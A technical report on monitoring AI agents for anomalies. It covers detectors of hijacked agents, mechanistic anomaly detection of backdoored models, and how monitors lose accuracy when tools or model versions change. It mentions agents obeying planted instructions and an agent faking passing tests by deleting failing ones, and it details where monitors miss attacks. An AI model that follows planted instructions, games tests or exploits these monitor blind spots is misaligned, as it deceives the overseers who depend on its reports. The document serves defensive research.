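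Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Neither collection included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Both also came from different sources than the training data, so unfamiliar tasks or formats may have triggered some of the alarms.

Because Trajectory Guard compares the plan with the task, it could in principle accept a new task whose plan makes sense. It performs worse on longer runs, with an F1 score of 0.96 on runs of two to five steps and 0.87 on runs of more than ten, because the 128 numbers it uses to represent a plan can't hold all the details of a long one. A new model version that does the same work in more, smaller steps could therefore cause false alarms.

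### Google's two-stage review

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection scans all of an agent's traffic with a lightweight statistical test and passes unusual sessions to a language model for closer examination. If the test flags 1% of 100,000 sessions, the language model has to read only 1,000. But the model can't catch anomalies in sessions that the test doesn't flag. If the test catches 80% of anomalies and the model confirms 90% of those, the system catches 72%.

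In the list_inventory example, the first stage flags the session because it contains many repetitive calls. The language model then concludes that the user is systematically copying the catalogue. It reports a critical finding with a probability of 95% and recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

In this design, the language model can clear a new but harmless session because it can read the request that led to it. But a request for the whole catalogue could also come from an employee doing a stocktake, and the model can't confirm that without the work order. Google plans to let customers describe in plain language what counts as an anomaly in their business and test those descriptions on past traffic. The system is in private preview, and Help Net Security gives no accuracy figures for it.

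### Nautilus Compass: reference examples with a gate

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a monitor for coding agents whose baseline is a list of short texts called anchors. Positive anchors describe good working habits, such as checking that a website really loads after an update. Negative anchors describe known mistakes, such as writing a password into the code. Compass compares each prompt from the user with the anchors:

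score = average similarity to the 3 closest positive anchors − the same for negative anchors

A prompt with weighted averages of 0.59 and 0.64 (all weights start at 1) scores −0.05. That is below the threshold of −0.032, so Compass adds a warning to the agent's instructions. Because Compass scores the user's prompts and not the agent's actions, it would miss an agent that does something dangerous in response to an ordinary request.

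The anchors change with feedback:

1. The user marks each warning as correct or false.
2. Each false warning multiplies the weight of the negative anchors behind it by 0.7, and each correct one multiplies it by 1.1.
3. Prompts that caused false warnings become positive anchors, and prompts that caused correct ones become negative anchors.
4. Compass tests the old and new anchors on the same set of prompts. It accepts the new ones only if AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects them if it falls by more than 0.01, and marks anything in between as marginal.

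The test before acceptance is a useful safeguard because users can easily silence an anchor. Three false warnings cut an anchor's weight to 0.34, and restoring it to 1 takes 12 correct ones. But the test is only as reliable as its prompts. Wang used 50 good and 50 bad prompts, which form 2,500 pairs. Getting 13 more pairs in the right order raises AUROC enough to pass, and a single prompt moving up the ranking can be enough to do that.

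Compass reached an AUROC of 0.92 on these 100 prompts, but only after Wang added anchors based on prompts it had got wrong. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for new prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test describes the results as still to come.

Compass is less reliable in new contexts, even harmless ones. Wang expects worse results in law, medicine or finance unless somebody rewrites the anchors. The anchors' style also matters, since those written as general maxims did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.51), and rewriting them as first-person descriptions of tasks raised the AUROC to 0.79. In Wang's own sessions, roughly 80% of false warnings came from automatic notices that the coding software inserted among the user's prompts. A filter now skips the known kinds of notice, but a software update could introduce others.

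### Looking for a change of reasons

Activations may reveal a problem before the agent acts on it. A method from 2024 compares a model's activations just before and just after it reads an outside text, such as a web page. If the page contains hidden instructions, the difference can show that the model has taken on a new task. But a setup guide that the user wants the agent to follow also gives it new tasks, so a difference alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

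Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way of checking whether a model produced an output for the same reasons as on trusted data. Paul Christiano proposed it in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post for the Alignment Research Center. In the post's main example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber replaces it with a fake, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes. Similarly, a coding agent might report that a program passes all its tests either because it repaired the program or because it deleted the failing tests.

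This approach should in theory cope well with harmless novelty, since an unusual input is not an anomaly if the model handles it in the usual way. But Christiano recognised that a model may also do something harmless for a new reason, and the detector may then flag it. The simplest version in the post uses a small number ε, larger than the share of bad cases in the trusted data. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the complete set of good reasons. The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

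Suppose that ε is 0.002 and the diamond appears safe for three reasons:

| Reason | Share of trusted cases: example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 95% | 99.85% |
| A guard stopped a thief | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| Somebody tampered with the cameras | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In example A, the detector can leave out tampering and still explain 99.9% of cases, so it flags tampering. It can't leave out the guard, because the other two reasons explain only 95.1%. In example B, the first reason alone explains 99.85%, above the required 99.8%, so the detector flags a successful guard just as it flags tampering.

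The post suggests using several sensors to separate these cases. When a guard keeps the diamond safe, that one fact explains both the camera picture and the reading of a pressure plate under the diamond, while a thief has to fake the two separately. ARC had not worked this idea out in detail. The post also says that, for some uses, it is acceptable to flag every unfamiliar case and have somebody check it.

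Experiments have used simpler substitutes for "reasons". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it named Bob. Researchers fitted a normal distribution to measurements of the model's internal state on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect answers to hard questions with Bob in the prompt. The average AUROC was 0.95, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*.

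Part of that success may have come from recognising the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detector on names that were not in the trusted data. Detection improved on only one task and got much worse on several, even though a new name is a harmless change. EleutherAI also found that harder questions visibly shifted the activations on some tasks, even when the model was answering normally.

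The results also depended on the model. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC across all detectors was 0.91 for Mistral 7B but 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is no better than guessing. A detector that works on one model may therefore fail on its replacement, even after relearning.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test more directly whether two outputs rely on the same parts of a model. They make many small, partly random changes to its parameters. After each change, they measure how improbable the altered model finds its original outputs, both on trusted examples and on the new input. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, these measurements should rise and fall together:

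score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(ℓ_z, ℓ_x)

Here ℓ_z and ℓ_x are the series of measurements for a trusted example and for the new input, and a low average correlation signals an anomaly. Keenan and colleagues tested the method on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 in every language-model test. In the hardest test for older methods, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance between activations had an AUROC of 0.55 on that test, while the new method had 0.98.

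The method is slow, taking 12 to 26 seconds per example on a powerful processor, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check alarms from a faster detector. The tests are also weak evidence about false alarms after a legitimate change, because the normal prompts resembled the trusted ones and every triggered reply was the same short insult. In a test with images, pictures of house numbers formed separate groups, far from the familiar images. House numbers are harmless, so the method would probably flag other harmless but unfamiliar inputs too.

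### What security teams report

IT Brew reports that 43.6% of the 525 security professionals surveyed for Abnormal AI's *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report* had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour. All of them worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to Help Net Security, about two in five rated their organisation very or extremely effective at maintaining baselines for agent behaviour, while nearly half chose "not at all effective". About 76% had baselines for people's sign-ins, compared with roughly half for AI agents. Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it benefits if companies worry about this gap. The answers are also opinions rather than measurements of how well any baseline works.

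Snowflake, a data-platform company, has published figures on real alarms. Its detector reads whole agent sessions and looks mainly for people who use agents to attack or misuse computer systems. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that it had flagged:

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
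| Possible | 2 | 0.3% |

At most 8% of the alarms were real, even counting every unresolved and possible case. Most of the authorised sessions involved work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The detector's confidence was a poor indicator of which sessions were harmful. Reviewers had to find out who had set the goal, whether that person had permission, and what the agent's actions had caused.

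Snowflake describes no learned baseline, so the figures don't measure how well one would perform. They also omit the total number of sessions and the number of missed attacks, so the false alarm rate and recall are unknown. But a baseline that ignored authorisation would face the same problem, since troubleshooting and permission checks are also rarer than routine work. The 561 authorised sessions could help such a baseline learn what unusual but legitimate work looks like, if the operator keeps the 26 unresolved ones out of the training data.

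## How agent detectors perform when tools and tasks change

The inventory agent's baseline can go out of date when its tasks, tools or model change. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effects of new tasks and new tools separately. An agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker has planted, for instance in an email, instead of the user's request.

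Most of the detectors in the study are classifiers trained on labelled examples of both normal and hijacked sessions, not novelty detectors, so the results apply to learned baselines only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because a novelty detector uses the same kind of trace and also has no training data from a new tool.

### New tasks with familiar tools

The main benchmark, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic traces from agents that work with email, banking, web pages, code or medical records. In 5,536 of them, an attacker hijacks the agent. The rest are 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 harmless sessions that look suspicious, and 1,500 in which the agent ignores planted instructions. Each of the benchmark's 103 tools appears in only one of the five domains.

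Four of the detectors differ in how much they know about tools:

- The behaviour detector uses ten features that name no tools, such as the number of steps and the length of the results.
- The tool-count detector adds how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, together with the ten features.
- The step-embedding detector turns the full text of each step into an embedding. It follows the design that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, describe.

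The researchers set each threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data, and never adjusted it on test data.

Detector performance changed little on 35 tasks that were missing from the training data. AUROC rose by 0.023 for the tool-count detector and fell by 0.020 for the sequence detector, and chance could explain both changes. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also report an F1 score of 0.983 on unfamiliar tasks from the same benchmark. But all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain use the same set of tools. A real agent's new task may need a new tool. For example, accountants might ask the inventory agent for yearly totals, and it would have to query the accounts database for the first time.

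### Tool coverage

To measure how unfamiliar the tools are, Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage, κ:

κ = test calls to tools that occur in the normal training traces / all test calls

If the inventory agent makes 1,000 calls after a change and 250 of them go to a new supplier database, coverage is 75%. Because coverage is a share of calls, one new tool that the agent uses often can lower it more than ten new tools that it rarely uses.

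The researchers then lowered coverage by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools in the test data, leaving the sessions otherwise unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False alarm rate, all known | False alarm rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Tool-count | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

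The tool-count detector performed best on familiar tools and worst on unfamiliar ones. Its performance declined gradually, and at 48% coverage its AUROC was 0.825, no better than the behaviour detector's. An operator who compares detectors only on familiar tools could therefore choose the one that will do worst after a large change.

Even with all tools known, the tool-count detector would be hard to use in practice. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, its precision is only 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. Precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they all looked suspicious.

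### Why unfamiliar tools caused false alarms

The false alarms came mainly from inputs that never appeared in training. The tool-count detector has one counter for each known tool. If a session uses only unknown tools, every counter is zero, which never happened in training. In a separate test, the researchers left one domain and all its tools out of training. The empty counters then added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the log-odds that a session was hijacked, which multiplies the odds by five to seven. That raises an estimated 20% chance of hijacking to roughly 60%, whatever the agent did in the session.

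The sequence detector replaces any unfamiliar tool name with a single "unknown tool" symbol. That symbol appeared in no training trace, so the network never learned how to handle it. In the domains left out of training, tool names raised the log-odds of harmless sessions by an average of 6.5 compared with the training data, which multiplies the odds by more than 600.

To fix this, the researchers replaced each tool name with the unknown symbol 20% of the time during training, so that the network also learned to judge sessions without the names. The false alarm rate then stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 at every level of coverage. Performance on familiar tools did not suffer, with an AUROC of 0.943. With no tools known, however, AUROC still fell to 0.794, because the network lacked the information that tool names provide.

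A novelty detector has a similar gap, because the designer of a next-event baseline has to choose a probability for unseen tools without any data. Hiding tool names while the baseline learns from normal runs might make that choice less arbitrary. This is an inference from the classifier results, and Abbasi and colleagues did not test it.

### Resetting the threshold without labels

When false alarms rise after a change, the quickest response is to raise the threshold until the number of alarms returns to normal. This requires only recent traces, without labels. Abbasi and colleagues tried it in the domains they had left out of training. They used 200 unlabelled traces from each new domain to set the threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of traces as it had on familiar data.

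The new threshold partly helped the tool-count detector. Its false alarm rate in the new domains had been between 0.503 and 0.722, and the average fell to between 0.217 and 0.312. The researchers calculated the sequence detector's performance at a 2% attack rate, an analysis they added after seeing related results. Its recall fell to between 0.123 and 0.273, which means it would catch about two to five of 20 hijacked sessions, compared with about 14 on familiar data.

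The low recall follows from the detector's poor ranking of sessions. Suppose that the scores of normal and hijacked sessions follow two normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.936 then corresponds to a gap of about 2.15 standard deviations between them. A threshold with a false alarm rate of 4.5% lies 1.70 standard deviations above the normal average:

recall on familiar tools = P(z > 1.70 − 2.15) ≈ 0.67

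In the new domains, the sequence detector's average AUROC was 0.69, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.70:

recall on unfamiliar tools = P(z > 1.70 − 0.70) ≈ 0.16

Both results are close to the measured ones. Moving the threshold can't restore the lost recall without bringing back the false alarms, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

The operator would have no warning of this, because the number of alarms looks normal again after the reset, and without labels nobody can see that most of them are false or that most attacks go undetected. The reset also relies on attacks being as common as before. If 10% of the new sessions were hijacked and the threshold flagged 6% of all sessions, the detector would miss 40% of the attacks even if it ranked sessions perfectly. A threshold set from 200 traces is also imprecise. With a target of 5%, the share it actually flags could easily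 be 2% or 8%.

Resetting the threshold makes more sense if the detector still ranks sessions well. The step-embedding detector reads the text of each step, so it processes a new tool name like any other text. Its AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959 in the new domains, but its old threshold no longer fitted. In three domains its false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%, and in the other two its recall fell from about 80% to 62% and 35%. A new threshold could plausibly correct much of that. The operator needs some labelled sessions, including anomalies, to check whether the detector still ranks sessions well, because recent alarm counts look the same either way.

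### Moving to a second benchmark

The researchers also tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs. They used 392 harmless and 2,294 hijacked sessions. Only 7.5% of the calls in these sessions went to tools known from AgentDrift. Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at chance level, with an AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520. The tool-count detector flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

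The same designs could learn the task, reaching between 0.741 and 0.996 when they trained on other AgentDojo sessions. But some of them had probably learned patterns created by the way each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and in under 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, nearly all hijacked sessions contained at least one of five fixed phrases that appeared in no harmless session. A baseline learned from one company's agent may likewise include incidental patterns in that company's data, such as the layout of its order numbers, so an operator cannot assume it will suit another agent.

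AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did much better. At each step, a language model reads the user's request and what the agent has done so far, and judges whether the newest action serves some other purpose. The monitor learns no baseline from past traces. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. This figure may be slightly high, since Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo.

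Good ranking did not make the monitor's alarms reliable. It flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, so if 2% of sessions are hijacked,

precision = (0.02 × 0.900) / (0.02 × 0.900 + 0.98 × 0.173) ≈ 0.096

In 1,000 sessions, the monitor would catch 18 of the 20 hijacked ones and raise about 170 false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, precision was 0.32 on AgentDojo but 0.054 on AgentDrift. This kind of monitor has no baseline to update when tools change, but its operator has to retest it whenever the language model behind it changes.

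The study covers one pair of benchmarks, which differ in tools, tasks, agents and the definition of "hijacked", so it can't show which difference caused the drop in performance. AgentDrift's domains also have no tools in common, which is more extreme than most real changes. When the researchers left out one part of AgentDojo at a time, the tool-count detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour detector.

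### Baselines learned from normal runs

Two other studies tested baselines built only from normal runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for runs in which a customer-service agent fails without an error message. Their baseline is the mean and standard deviation of the model's activations during successful runs. They score each run by how far its most unusual step is from that mean.

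To imitate a changed agent, the researchers made the model's word choices more random and recorded 150 new runs. With the old baseline, AUROC fell from 0.818 for the original agent to 0.793 for the changed one. It rose to 0.814 after they relearned the baseline from successful new runs. The change was mild, since the model and tools stayed the same. Only 41 of the new runs were successful, so differences this small may be partly due to chance.

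Replacing the language model that played the customer had a much larger effect on a detector that compares the text of a run with that of successful runs. The text-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activation-based detector rose slightly. A change in how users write could have a similar effect, even if the agent stays the same.

The study also suggests that mistakes in the relearning data harm activation-based detectors less than text-based ones. When 30% of the runs labeled successful were actually failures, the activation-based detector's AUROC hardly changed, but the text-based detector's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation baseline averages over steps, most of which look normal even in a failed run. The text baseline uses one embedding per run, so the distinctive wording of a failure affects it directly.

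*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) tests how replacing an agent's tools affects a detector called Praetor. Praetor learns from normal traces which tools may follow each sequence of up to three earlier calls, and which arguments are usual at each point. It blocks any call that does not fit. Blocked calls caused 2.0% of legitimate tasks to fail before the change, and 24.0% after 20% of the agent's tools were replaced at random.

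Praetor relearns only from blocked calls that a person has approved. One update with 350 approved sequences reduced the failure rate to 3.8%. Dang estimates the approval work at 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence. Resetting the threshold would take minutes, but the detector would not learn which new tool sequences are legitimate.

The test used only normal traffic, so it does not show how well Praetor blocked attacks after the update. Ninety seconds may also be too little time to judge an unfamiliar sequence. Praetor is meant for agents with a narrow job, since an agent with open-ended tasks would keep producing unapproved sequences.

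### Changes in models and tools

Developers announce some of the effects of a new model. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* states that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6, reasons more and starts fewer helper agents. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 states that requests that ran without extended reasoning on Opus 4.8 run with it by default on Opus 5. Operators can expect such upgrades to change the number of calls, the length of replies or the time per step, all of which a baseline may include.

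Other effects of changing the model version appear only in tests. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven versions of Claude, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across versions, but output for tasks that required a strict format did not. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. A single average over all the tasks could have hidden these problems.

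Models can also change without a new name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect in an experiment with GPT-4o in May 2026, but an effect of exactly zero in all eight repeats in June under the same dated version name. The paper infers a silent update, but a fault in the test could also explain the zeros.

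Tools also change silently. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers and found that seven tools changed behavior while every server's version number stayed the same. A deployment log that records only version numbers would not have shown any of these changes.

### Working through a planned model upgrade

Suppose the operator of the inventory agent wants to move it to a new model version. None of these studies tested a complete upgrade with a relearned baseline, so the procedure below is an inference from their separate results. The figures for the agent are invented.

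When upgrading an agent's model, the operator saves the old baseline and leaves the instructions and tools unchanged, so that the new model is the most likely cause of any difference. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) requires the operator to suspend the agent when its model version changes, discard its baseline and threshold, build new ones, and return the agent to service only after it passes its tests. The paper tests its monitor only on simulated data. If the old version is still available, the operator can keep it running with its old baseline until the new version passes.

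The operator takes 200 past tasks that people have confirmed as legitimate and runs each several times on both versions, in a copy of the inventory system where mistakes do no harm. Old recordings are not enough for this comparison because, as *Chronicle* (2026) explains, a rerun seldom follows the same path when model output varies and the data behind the tools has changed. *Chronicle*'s method returns recorded results for some steps and executes the others afresh. A recording has no result for a call that the old version never made, so the operator needs the copy to run such calls.

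The operator has no good way to identify the risky tasks and rerun only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no measure that always predicts which answers will get worse.

**Compare the outcomes.** *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for this, the share of requests on which two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or refusing:

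D = P(outcome with the old version ≠ outcome with the new version)

Suppose the old and new versions differ on 9% of tasks (D = 9%), while two runs of the old version differ on 3%. Ordinary variation explains only part of the difference, so somebody should read the 18 or so tasks whose outcome changed. D does not count answers that have become wrong but are still of the same type, so the operator also has to check whether the answers are correct.

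Suppose the old version of an agent averaged 40 calls per stocktake, with a standard deviation of 4, and the alarm goes off above 52. The new version makes fewer calls, as Anthropic reported for Opus 4.7, and needs only 28. If a fault makes the agent repeat itself and adds 16 calls, the run totals 44 and the alarm doesn't go off.

| | Normal run | Alarm above | Faulty run | Faulty runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
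| Old version, old baseline | 40 calls | 52 | 56 calls | 84% |
| New version, old baseline | 28 calls | 52 | 44 calls | 2% |
| New version, new baseline | 28 calls | 40 | 44 calls | 84% |

The problem would go unnoticed because there would be no false alarms, as when the web service's traffic fell. To test many features at once, *AgentAssay* (2026) summarises each run as a list of numbers, including how often the agent used each tool. It then compares the two versions using Hotelling's T², a test related to the Mahalanobis distance.

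The operator builds the new baseline only from runs of the new version that had a correct final result. Otherwise, a fault in the new version, such as reporting stock that it never counted, would become part of the baseline. Narayanan and Nagaraj call for 500 runs for the riskiest agents and a human check of at least 10% of them. That share can be too low. If 2% of 400 runs contain the fault, a sample of 40 has a 43% chance of missing all of them. Where possible, it is safer to check every run automatically, for example against the final state of the stock database.

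A detector's threshold has to account for the sample sizes it will compare in operation. Narayanan and Nagaraj compare the average embedding of 500 baseline runs with that of the latest 100. They show that setting the threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline makes it too low, because the variance of the difference between the averages is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves but to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in operation. In their simulation, the low threshold flagged about 90% of agents that had not changed.

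Five runs of one task show how much the agent varies on it, but repeating the same 200 tasks also doesn't cover requests users have yet to make. The threshold should therefore allow for tasks outside the stored set, and the operator should expect to reset it once real sessions arrive.

The operator should test the new baseline on tasks that were not used in the relearning. Some of these should be legitimate tasks that look suspicious, since they raised the most false alarms in AgentDrift. The test should also include faulty and hijacked runs from the new version itself. In recordings of the old version's failures, the new baseline could flag behavior that was normal for the old version instead of the failure. The operator should count results separately for each kind of task, as Chishti and colleagues recommend, and calculate tool coverage. If the new version sends a third of its calls to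 a tool that the old one rarely used, results from the old version are little guide to performance on sessions that use that tool.

**The new version and its baseline can be released in stages.** At first, they handle perhaps 5% of sessions, while the old version and its baseline handle the rest. People review the alarms and a random sample of sessions that raised none, because missed anomalies don't raise alarms. Sessions that use an unfamiliar tool go straight to a reviewer, because their scores depend on inputs that the baseline has never learned from. The next update can then include the sessions that the reviewer approves as legitimate, as in Praetor.

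After the release, the operator reruns 20 of the stored tasks every night. If their results shift while the deployment log shows no change, the model or a tool has probably changed without notice. The operator should then stop automatic relearning until someone finds the cause.
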